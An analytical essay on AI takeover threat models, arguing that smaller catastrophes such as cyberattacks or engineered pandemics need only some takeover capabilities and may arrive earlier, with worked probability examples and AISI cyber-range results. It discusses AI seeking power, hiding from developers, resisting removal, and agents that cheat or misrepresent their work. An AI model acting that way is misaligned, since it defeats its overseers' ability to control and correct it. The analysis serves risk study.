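# AI catastrophes short of takeover: which need only some dangerous capabilities, and whether they would serve as warnings

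## Why AI takeover is said to need many capabilities at once

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems permanently remove humanity's control over its future. People who worry about it are mostly concerned about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and that collects money, computing power and influence because those help with almost any goal. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is one of the fullest statements of this concern. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at about 5% by 2070, and later raised it to more than 10%. He contrasts it with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people containing it.

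AI could also do enormous harm without a takeover. Someone might use it to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, or an automated system that a whole industry relies on might fail. People often discuss these dangers alongside takeover, but they don't require the same AI capabilities.

That difference matters because a common reason for calm about AI is that taking over the world would require great skill at many things at once, and current systems are very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. This is the weakest-link argument, which holds that takeover stays impossible while any one required capability is below the level needed. The argument is strong, but it justifies much less reassurance than people take from it.

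### What a takeover would involve

Carlsmith goes through the means by which an AI might gain power and the obstacles it would meet. Condensed to six items, and with planning added from his definition of the systems he worries about, the capability set for takeover (the group of abilities that the outcome calls for) looks roughly like this:

- Hacking: breaking into computers to get money, information, processing power or control of machinery. What counts is how an attack fares against the defences of its own time.
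- Persuasion: getting people to help through payment, promises, deception or threats, and tilting politics in a useful direction.
- Strategic planning: choosing and ordering steps against opponents who notice and react.
- Weapons and technology research, some of which needs laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments.
- Concealment from governments, banks, data centres and the AI's own developer. Large research or manufacturing projects are hard to hide.
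- Self-maintenance: staying in operation, which means securing computers to run on and keeping copies out of reach.

His own list also includes coordination among copies of an AI, financial resources and control of automated factories. He offers the items on it as illustrations and does not claim that a takeover needs all of them.

### The argument step by step

Number the required capabilities from 1 to n; in the list above, n is 6. The argument then runs as follows.

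1. Takeover requires every capability from 1 to n.
2. Each capability i has a requirement level rᵢ, which is how good an AI must be at it for takeover to be possible.
3. A surplus in one capability does not make up for a shortfall in another.
4. The AI's actual level, cᵢ, is below rᵢ for at least one capability.

Takeover is therefore impossible while that shortfall lasts. In symbols, takeover is possible only if cᵢ ≥ rᵢ for every i. Nobody has a common scale for hacking and persuasion, but the argument doesn't need one, because it compares each capability only with its own requirement. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since an AI that met it might not attempt takeover, or might try and fail through bad luck.

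A small example shows the mechanism. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

| Capability | Required (r) | Actual (c) | c − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60 | 95 | +35 |
| Persuasion | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Strategic planning | 80 | 45 | −35 |
| Weapons and technology research | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Concealment | 65 | 70 | +5 |
| Self-maintenance | 40 | 50 | +10 |

This AI still cannot take over, even though its average score of 66 exceeds the average requirement of 61 and its surplus in hacking is exactly as large as its deficit in planning. It can break into almost any network, but it takes the wrong things in the wrong order, tips off defenders early and cannot counter their response. Raising its hacking score to 100 would not help, but raising its planning score to 80 would remove the barrier even if every other score stayed the same. Until that last improvement, anyone who asked only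 whether the AI could take over would have answered no.

Hacking is the row with some real data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's Astra model can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities. In November the company gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for this work. OpenAI's own figures, listed in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, include 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox and working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. That is a very high c, but how it compares with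 r is unknown, because nobody has measured how much hacking a takeover would take.

### Who holds which part

No single author makes the argument in the form above. It is an assembly.

The idea that an AI would have to get many things right to take over comes mainly from sceptics of AI doom. They point out that humanity holds nearly all the physical resources, can live and fight without computers, and can inspect or delete an AI throughout its development. A plan to overcome these advantages has several very hard steps. The AI probably couldn't work out some of them by calculation alone, so it would have to run real-world experiments, which take time, go wrong and leave traces.

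The idea that the level of capability needed for takeover changes over time comes mainly from Carlsmith. He argues that whether an AI's attempt to gain power succeeds depends on both its absolute ability and the strength of the opposition. He expects future opposition to be better equipped than it was in 2021, partly because defenders will have AI of their own.

The last premise is that AI ability is uneven. A system has a jagged capability profile when it is far better at some tasks than at others that look equally hard to people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) comes closest to the weakest-link conclusion. It suggests that a highly jagged system may be a specialist that lacks the breadth to carry out complex plans across several domains, and that it would still need people to make up for its weaknesses.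 Such a system would arguably pose a lower risk of autonomous loss of control than one with more even abilities. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and ask for experiments to test it.

### Will the weak capabilities stay weak?

The argument reassures only for as long as the profile stays jagged. There is a good case that it will for some time. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk by a policy researcher at Georgetown University, collects examples of lopsided ability: models that answered half of a set of PhD-level science questions but could not reliably count how often two lines crossed, and a Claude model that ran a small office shop, passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss. Those models are old now. Her reasons for expecting the pattern to continue have aged better:

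- Training works best where someone can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and code. Nobody can score a business strategy until years later.
- Some work depends on context that is hard to put into text, such as whom to call and which guidance is out of date.
- Some settings contain adversaries who are trying to make the system fail.
- Some tasks need hands, or experience that comes only from using them.

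Toner does not apply these reasons to takeover, but they fit it closely. Seizing power requires long-range strategy with slow feedback, has whole governments as adversaries, and is partly physical. If her account is right, planning is a more plausible weakest link than hacking, which is mostly code and can be tested quickly.

However, gaps between capabilities can close fast. Morris and colleagues propose measuring these gaps with a jaggedness index. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, capping the result so that one extreme value does not dominate. The index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so it is zero for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. Their example uses a mathematics contest and a test of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored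 1.99 standard deviations above the human baseline in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, for an index of 1.50. The index for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.91, mostly because the puzzle score rose from 41% to 75%, past the human average of 64.2%. Two tasks are weak evidence, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration of the method. Still, a clear weakness became a modest strength in one model generation, and if planning improved that quickly, the argument would not hold for long.

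Sceptics and their critics also disagree about whether one system is ever likely to be good at everything on the list. Sceptics argue that a generalist loses to a team of specialists, and that developers will fix only the flaws that matter for the work they sell. Critics reply that this work requires the capabilities on the list. Companies want AI that can plan, negotiate, secure networks, do engineering and run large organisations, and general-purpose models have tended to improve at such things together. The answer depends heavily on what r measures. If r is a fixed bar, an AI need only be good enough at each item, and all-round progress will get it there. If r depends on beating other AIs that specialise in defence, it rises along with c, and a generalist could stay below it indefinitely.

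### Does a takeover really need every item?

The opposition an AI meets can also weaken. When companies and governments hand factories, weapons or decisions to automated systems, an AI needs less capability to take control of them. It could then cross the threshold for takeover without any change in its own abilities.

A bigger problem for the argument is that AI systems may be able to make up for capabilities they lack. Carlsmith writes that the systems he has in mind "need not outperform humans in all strategically relevant domains", and his discussion of mechanisms shows how they could compensate. They could buy human labour with stolen or earned money, rely on human sympathisers for judgement and physical work, or cooperate with AI systems that have different strengths. It makes no difference to Carlsmith whether one AI or many disempower humanity. He also allows for mostly peaceful routes,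 in which AI systems gain power by providing valuable goods and services, and these might require very little weapons research.

If there are several possible routes to takeover, each with its own list of capabilities and required levels, then takeover is possible when c is at least r for every capability on at least one list. Each route still fails if the AI falls short on a single capability, but ruling out takeover would require finding such a shortfall on every route, including routes no one has thought of. The argument is strongest against the scenario of a lone AI that defeats everyone by force, and it weakens as the number of plausible routes grows.

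The weakest-link argument is a decent reason to think that current systems cannot take over. But we can't use it to predict when that will change, and it would probably give us little warning.

### What the conclusion covers

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that AI systems cannot take over yet. It implies nothing about smaller events. A lesser disaster might require only some of the capabilities needed for full takeover, or the same ones at lower levels. In the example above, an AI that scores 95 in hacking could stay below the planning requirement for decades and still be able to wreck a banking system.

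Safety policy has for some years worked on the assumption that single capabilities can be dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, names six abilities, any one of which should trigger costly precautions:

- talking a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state to field far more damaging weapons of that kind;
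- making professional persuasion much cheaper for a given effect;
- greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state's hacking operations;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws;
- automating or greatly accelerating research on AI itself.

He screened for abilities that carry a serious chance of very large damage even after society has had time to respond. With fraud, for example, banks could react to early incidents by investing in detection, which would reduce the potential losses before they became enormous. None of the six requires an AI that is good at everything on the takeover list.

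Even disasters that need only some dangerous capabilities usually need more than one. Morris and colleagues note that planning a biological attack or working through a cyber exploit takes a combination of reasoning, coding and domain knowledge, and they doubt that a model with very low general ability would have much effect on society, however strong it was in particular areas. In many of these disasters, the AI also has a human partner. Toner expects combinations of people and AI to matter for a long time because people can make up for what the AI does poorly. This is useful in ordinary office work, but it also means that a criminal or a government can supply the planning an AI lacks, so the AI's weaknesses would not prevent the disaster. Whether such disasters would also come earlier than a takeover depends on how far apart the capability levels required for each are.

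### A scale of severity

"Smaller than takeover" covers everything from one ransomware attack to the death of half the world, so it helps to define thresholds. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have set several.

The lowest thresholds for catastrophe are legal ones. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable general models) will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion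 in damage, but later amended it to follow California's model, including the 50-person threshold. These thresholds determine when a developer's duties begin, and they are far below what most people would call a global catastrophe.

Karnofsky set a higher bar, looking for threats with a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion or a non-trivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. That definition may change, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

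Carlsmith sets the threshold for high-impact power-seeking at $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. He counts the collective damage from AI systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives, but not damage from human misuse or ordinary malfunction. Bostrom and Ćirković suggested in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that an event killing 10 million people or costing $10 trillion clearly qualifies as a global catastrophe, while one killing 10,000 does not. Researchers often use this standard.

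| Line | People | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53, amended RAISE Act) | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| Tripwire threats | no figure | more than $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on likelihood |
| Severe harm (Preparedness Framework, 2025) | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| High-impact power-seeking | no figure | more than $1 trillion |
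| Global catastrophe | 10 million dead | $10 trillion |
| Existential catastrophe | permanent loss of humanity's potential | no figure |

The threshold for a global catastrophe is 200,000 times the number of victims needed to meet the Californian definition, so an event can be legally catastrophic but very small on a world scale.

The bottom row differs in kind from the rest because an existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three forms, which are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. They stress that even a civilisation-scale disaster is none of these if people survive with the means to rebuild and keep a real say over their future. Takeover belongs in this row as a form of disempowerment, though Carlsmith treats the claim that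 such a loss of power would be an existential catastrophe as a separate step in his argument. A takeover does not have to pass through the rows above, since AI systems could in principle take control with few deaths and a growing economy.

A sub-existential catastrophe is a disaster with mass deaths or very large economic loss from which humanity can recover. The term covers roughly all non-permanent harm at or above the severe-harm line. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of takeover, that could make people act against the larger risk.

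## Why a smaller disaster needs fewer capabilities, and how much earlier it could come

An AI that could take over the world could presumably also do a lot of lesser damage. Under two conditions, a smaller disaster becomes possible no later than takeover does. This doesn't mean the smaller disaster would come first. It could become possible ten years earlier or on the same day, depending on how unevenly AI capabilities develop and on what the disaster requires.

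### The subset argument

Let N be the set of capabilities needed for takeover, with requirement levels rᵢ as before, and let S be a partial set, containing some but not all members of N. The argument has two premises.

1. The disaster is possible once AI is good enough at every capability in S.
2. For each capability in S, the level that the disaster requires, qᵢ, is no higher than the level that takeover requires. In symbols, qᵢ ≤ rᵢ.

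Whenever takeover is possible, AI systems must be at or above rᵢ for every capability in N. Every capability in S is also in N, and qᵢ is no higher than rᵢ, so the systems are at or above qᵢ for everything in S. The smaller disaster is therefore possible too.

A capability arrives on the day AI first reaches the required level, assuming AI doesn't get worse afterwards. The disaster becomes possible when the last capability in S arrives, and takeover becomes possible when the last capability in N arrives. Because S is part of N, the disaster becomes possible no later than takeover.

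A disaster that needs only some of the capabilities required for takeover becomes possible no later than takeover does, but not necessarily earlier. Both become possible at the same time if the last capability to arrive is one the disaster also needs. For example, if long-range planning arrives last, a disaster that needs hacking and long-range planning becomes possible only when takeover does. Because the disaster can't become possible later than takeover, the probability that it is possible by 2035 must be at least as high as the probability that takeover is, even for someone with no idea of the dates.

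A real list shows how much harm can remain after an item drops out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, describes his team's attempt to work out how AI could kill every human being, which is a more extreme outcome than takeover. They concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
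- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

Vermeer's team thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. They include the last because killing the survivors would take further action after society had started to collapse. Starting a nuclear war would not require that follow-up. The team judged that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild. So an AI could lack the last of the four and still cause one of the worst events in history.

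### Eight capabilities over ten years

An invented example can show what determines how much earlier a smaller disaster could come than takeover. Suppose takeover needs eight capabilities, say the six listed earlier plus coordination among copies and control of automated factories, while a smaller disaster needs only two of them, at the same levels. Each capability arrives at a random time in the next ten years, with every date equally likely, independently of the others.

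The chance that any one capability has arrived by year t is t/10. The chance that both capabilities needed for the disaster have arrived is (t/10)², and the chance that all eight needed for takeover have arrived is (t/10)⁸. After five years, there is a 25% chance that the disaster is possible and a 0.4% chance that takeover is. After eight years, the chances are 64% and 17%.

The last of k such arrivals comes, on average, after 10 × k/(k + 1) years. That gives 6.7 years for the disaster and 8.9 for takeover, so the average gap is 2.2 years. The gap shrinks quickly as the disaster's list grows:

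| Capabilities the disaster needs | Possible after (average) | Average gap before takeover | Chance of no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 years | 3.9 years | 1 in 8 |
| 2 | 6.7 years | 2.2 years | 2 in 8 |
| 4 | 8.0 years | 0.9 years | 4 in 8 |
| 7 | 8.8 years | 0.1 years | 7 in 8 |

The last column follows from symmetry. Each of the eight capabilities is equally likely to arrive last, and there is no gap when the last to arrive is one the disaster needs.

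The gap varies widely around these averages. With two capabilities, it is zero in a quarter of cases and averages about three years in the rest. It is under a year (counting the zeros) in about 41% of cases and over five years in about 14%. So "roughly two years of notice" would be a poor summary of the example even if all its assumptions were true.

AI could cause more than one kind of disaster, so on average the first becomes possible sooner than a particular one does. If there are three, each needing a separate pair of the eight capabilities, the first becomes possible after an average of 4.6 years.

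The gap between the smaller disaster and takeover depends most on how spread out the arrival dates are. Delaying all eight capabilities equally postpones both outcomes by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. If the same arrivals are spread over one year instead of ten, the average gap is about 81 days. If all eight capabilities reach their required levels at the same moment, the gap is zero.

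The evidence is mixed on which of these cases is closer to reality. Morris and colleagues expect a rising floor of general ability to make dangerous peaks more likely, which would bring the arrival dates somewhat closer together. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. Toner's reasons for expecting progress to stay uneven also suggest that the dates will be widely spread. So there is probably a gap, but nobody has measured it.

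### Lower requirements widen the gap

A disaster would usually need its two capabilities at a lower level than a takeover would, although we have so far assumed the same level for both. A disaster only has to last long enough to do its damage, while a takeover has to be permanent.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) discusses a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. The AI resists removal, but people eventually take the systems offline. The *Playbook* classes this as "bounded" loss of control, meaning severe harm short of existential catastrophe. The AI has some of the self-maintenance that takeover requires, but only enough to resist removal for a while. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which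 bounded and "strict" loss of control are equally severe but differ in persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to stop. When a smaller disaster differs from a larger one only in persistence, both premises of the subset argument are nearly true by definition.

The capabilities required can be very limited. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as something people have at several levels, so losing it at a less crucial level need not mean losing it higher up. On this basis, it concludes that AI far below superintelligence can already cause some loss of control, and has been able to for a long time.

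Suppose each capability takes 60% as long to reach the level the disaster needs as to reach the level takeover needs. A capability good enough for takeover in year 5 is then good enough for the disaster in year 3. The two-capability disaster becomes possible after 4.0 years on average instead of 6.7, and the average gap before takeover grows from 2.2 years to 4.9. There is always some gap, even when the disaster needs the last capability to arrive. If all eight capabilities rise in lockstep and reach the takeover level in year 10, the disaster is possible in year 6, whereas the original example gave no gap in this case. If all eight arrive within one year, the average gap is about six months.

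A smaller disaster could come well before a takeover only if AI takes time to climb from the lower level of capability to the higher one. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published by the research group AI Impacts around 2018, reports that single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress are rare, with about five verified cases across all technologies. This is some evidence that most capabilities probably won't go from harmless to world-conquering in one step. But a jump much smaller than ten years of progress could still close a gap of a year or two.

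### Disasters that need something takeover does not

The subset argument fails if the smaller disaster requires a capability that takeover doesn't, or a higher level of one that both require. This is easy to overlook because takeover sounds harder in every respect.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on extinction risk, argues in its reply to Vermeer, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that taking control requires far less than killing all humans directly. People who seize power rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, with some 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the population. The comparison has limits, since the Dutch faced an army that was already in the country, but the same reasoning applies to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. An AI that gained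 power by threats and persuasion might never need to design a pathogen, so causing such a pandemic could require more weapons research than takeover does.

Carlsmith allows for peaceful routes to takeover, which raise the same problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* uses a distinction from the International AI Safety Report between active loss of control, in which AI systems get around or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or strong trust in its judgement. An AI that gained lasting power passively might need little skill in hacking or concealment.

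If the lists don't overlap, takeover can become possible before the smaller disaster. Suppose a peaceful takeover needs four capabilities and an engineered pandemic needs two different ones, with arrival dates drawn at random as before. In one case out of three, the last of the six to arrive is one of the pandemic's two, so takeover becomes possible first.

In practice, I put less weight on this than the one-in-three figure suggests, because an AI trusted to run governments and large companies would probably be a general-purpose system with strong technical skills anyway. Still, the claim that smaller disasters can't come later than takeover is secure only where someone has compared the requirements of a specific disaster with those of a specific route to takeover.

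### One bottleneck for both

The same missing capability might be holding back both a smaller disaster and a takeover. A plausible candidate is reliability over long tasks, the ability to carry out hundreds of steps without an error that ruins the whole task. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. But the systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work, and people have to step in. The missing capability could also be memory or planning, since Morris and colleagues name these as things a model probably needs at some minimum level before its strengths matter much.

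Suppose reliability is one of the eight capabilities and arrives in year 9, while the other seven keep their random dates. Suppose also that the disaster needs only reliability and one other capability. On average, the disaster then becomes possible after 9.05 years and takeover after 9.29, a gap of just under three months. If reliability arrives last, there is no gap.

This objection is strong against disasters that an AI causes on its own, but much weaker when a person is using the AI, because the person can check each step, discard the failures and start again. The disaster then needs only the other capability, which arrives after 5.0 years on average. That leaves a gap of more than four years before takeover, almost twice as long as in the original example. A shared bottleneck would therefore leave little time for accidents and autonomous attacks before takeover, but would hardly change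 when misuse could happen.

### When AI research is one of the early capabilities

It would be more worrying if the partial set included the ability to do AI research. AI that can improve AI might produce every other capability in N within months, shortening what would otherwise be a long gap.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, expect that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and offers a large competitive advantage. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

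Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on whether the research labour added by better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues use a measure called the returns to research effort, which is above 1 when the added labour has the larger effect and progress speeds up. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the figure stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

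In the example with eight capabilities, if AI research belongs to S, AI can already do it by the time the disaster is possible, so the whole gap falls in the period of faster progress. An immediate tenfold speed-up would cut the average gap from 2.2 years to 81 days. If progress instead accelerated at a steady percentage rate, reaching ten times its original pace after a year and a half, a gap of 2.2 years would shrink to just under one year.

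There are several reasons to think the gap would shrink less than this. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and partly indirect. Experiments need computing power, and it is unclear whether a shortage would hold progress back. A large training run can take three months or more, already longer than 81 days. Feedback is also faster for code than for biology, where results depend on slow real-world tests. Automated research could therefore improve hacking much faster than weapons research or the control of factories, so takeover could still be some time away.

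Morris and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility, that a sufficiently advanced AI could direct its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses, though they think it more likely that uneven ability will last. This possibility is the strongest objection to expecting a long gap before the remaining capabilities arrive, because it applies even if capabilities are very uneven today. If AI could improve itself this way, an early disaster would be a sign that those capabilities were close, and there might be little time to act on the warning.

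### Defences that improve in the meantime

The capability level a disaster requires also changes over time. Suppose AI scores 50 on some capability and gains 10 points a year, and the disaster now requires 60. If that requirement stays fixed, the disaster becomes possible in one year. If defenders raise it by 6 points a year, the gap shrinks by only 4 points a year, and the disaster becomes possible in two and a half years. If they raise it by 10 points a year, the disaster never becomes possible.

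Defenders could therefore prevent the early danger, or end it after a while. In hacking, Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. Defence is harder in biology, because even if AI speeds up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, as it might, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. A pandemic risk that appears early is thus more likely to last than a software risk.

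Better defences don't always lengthen the gap between the disaster and takeover. Defences that protect what both outcomes depend on delay both, but if they protect only against the smaller disaster, qᵢ can rise above rᵢ, in which case the second premise of the subset argument no longer holds. For example, a country that secured its power grid and banks while handing more government decisions to AI could end up more exposed to takeover than to a blackout.

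### Does the ability to take over grow smoothly?

There is a related argument that takeover would approach gradually even if individual capabilities improve in leaps. It comes from a debate about whether one company or country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead over everyone else, in technology and other respects, large enough to make taking over the world possible. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that this could happen even if AI transformed the economy over years, like a faster Industrial Revolution. A technological lead of between four months and three years might be enough.

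He later withdrew a key step in his argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

In the discussion below that review, a commenter argued that each capability tends to improve in a burst, when people first pursue it successfully and make the easy gains, and then levels off. Someone replied that if taking over the world needs many capabilities, the bursts might average out "thanks to law of large numbers", in which case the ability to take over would grow smoothly and be spread fairly evenly among rival groups. The person replying added "Or not. Idk." and called the question important to model and forecast, but offered no test of the idea.

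If it is right, narrow disasters should be more surprising than takeover, because one breakthrough could suddenly complete a set of two required capabilities but would rarely complete a set of eight. The example above shows a milder version of this effect. The date when the two-capability disaster becomes possible has a standard deviation of 2.4 years, compared with 1.0 for takeover, so the disaster is harder to forecast. If capabilities were spread evenly among rivals, takeover would also come later, since it requires an advantage over the others and a disaster often doesn't.

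However, averaging fits badly with the weakest-link argument. Bursts average out only if takeover depends on something like the total or mean of the capabilities, so that a surplus in hacking can make up for a shortfall in planning. By that measure, the hypothetical AI in the earlier table could already take over, and the gap would disappear. If every capability is strictly necessary, takeover goes from impossible to possible on the day the last one arrives, even if all eight have been improving smoothly for years. So anyone who relies on the weakest link for reassurance can't also count on seeing takeover approach gradually.

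AI Impacts considers a similar idea, which it calls payoff thresholds. Boats might improve steadily for centuries, but one first reaches the next island on a particular day. The group finds this a weak reason to expect sudden change, because people who see a large prize beyond a threshold will spend heavily to reach it, and the cost will offset much of the gain. That argument seems less convincing for takeover, because companies pay for better planning and software, and the ability to take over would be a by-product whose value nobody had factored into that spending.

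They argue that by the time a system is adequate at the weakest of the skills takeover requires, it may be far better than people at the others. In the example, the first of the eight capabilities arrives after 1.1 years on average, nearly eight years before takeover becomes possible. AI Impacts, like Toner, expects people to combine a machine's skills with their own, as drivers did with satellite navigation long before cars could drive themselves. The early capabilities could therefore do harm well before the last one arrives.

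### From possible to actual

All the dates above are for when something becomes possible. For it to happen, a person or an AI has to act, and the action has to work. Kokotajlo notes that even a group with a decisive strategic advantage might be "too cautious or too ethical to try". Vermeer's team likewise asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

Whether the smaller disaster happens before takeover becomes possible depends on the length of the gap and on how likely someone is to cause the disaster each year. Suppose the gap is 2.2 years and the yearly chance is constant once the smaller disaster is possible. If that chance is 1%, the disaster happens before takeover becomes possible only about 2% of the time. At 10% a year the figure is 21%, and at 50% it is 79%. With a gap of 81 days and a yearly chance of 10%, the figure is about 2%.

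The order in which disasters become possible is a poor guide to the order in which they happen, unless somebody is eager to cause the smaller one. A smaller disaster that becomes possible before takeover can still happen after takeover has become possible, or never. For misuse, the yearly chance depends on how many people want to cause such a disaster and how many of them can get hold of a capable system. For an AI acting on its own, it depends on whether the AI would risk a limited attack before it could take over.

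## Disasters within reach of a partial set: cyberattack, engineered disease and automated systems that fail

The eight-capability example used invented requirements, but people do worry about large cyberattacks, outbreaks of engineered disease, and failures of automated systems entrusted with important decisions. In each case, something other than the AI does work that an AI taking over would have to do itself. A criminal picks the targets, a virus spreads on its own, or a commander believes a report. The evidence is uneven. Testers have measured AI hacking ability many times, there is one large published laboratory trial in biology, and the evidence on automated systems consists mostly of incidents.

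### Cyberattack

Three attacks from before capable AI show what makes a cyberattack costly.

- In December 2015, hackers whom the United States links to Russia remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. They had spent months inside the companies' networks beforehand. Staff switched the breakers back by hand, and power returned within about six hours.
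- In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code, known as NotPetya, spread by itself from computer to computer, partly by means of a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and made the machines unusable. It crippled the shipping line Maersk and the drug company Merck, among many others. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.
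- In May 2021, criminals entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast, with a leaked password for an old remote-access account. Their ransomware hit the company's business computers. The company itself then shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

The attackers had to break in each time, but the break-ins don't explain the size of the damage. The Ukrainian attack took the most preparation but did limited harm because the equipment still had manual controls. NotPetya was expensive because thousands of firms had connected their computers in ways that let the code spread. The Colonial hackers may never have accessed the machinery that moves the fuel.

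An AI used in such an attack therefore has to be able to hack and, if the attack takes months, to stay hidden to some degree. A person can supply the motive, choose the targets and launder the money, and the attack spreads through the victims' own networks. Long-range planning helps, but the attacker doesn't need to control anything afterwards. NotPetya's creators, for example, didn't control where it spread.

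#### What the tests have measured

The best data come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

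A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own. Better evidence came from Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. The April version had got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part, but the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

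These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every 8 months, or slightly less than threefold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not show where it would fail.

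So the institute built a harder range, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from it. The designers planted no route in, so a model had to find its own. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the research department's systems.

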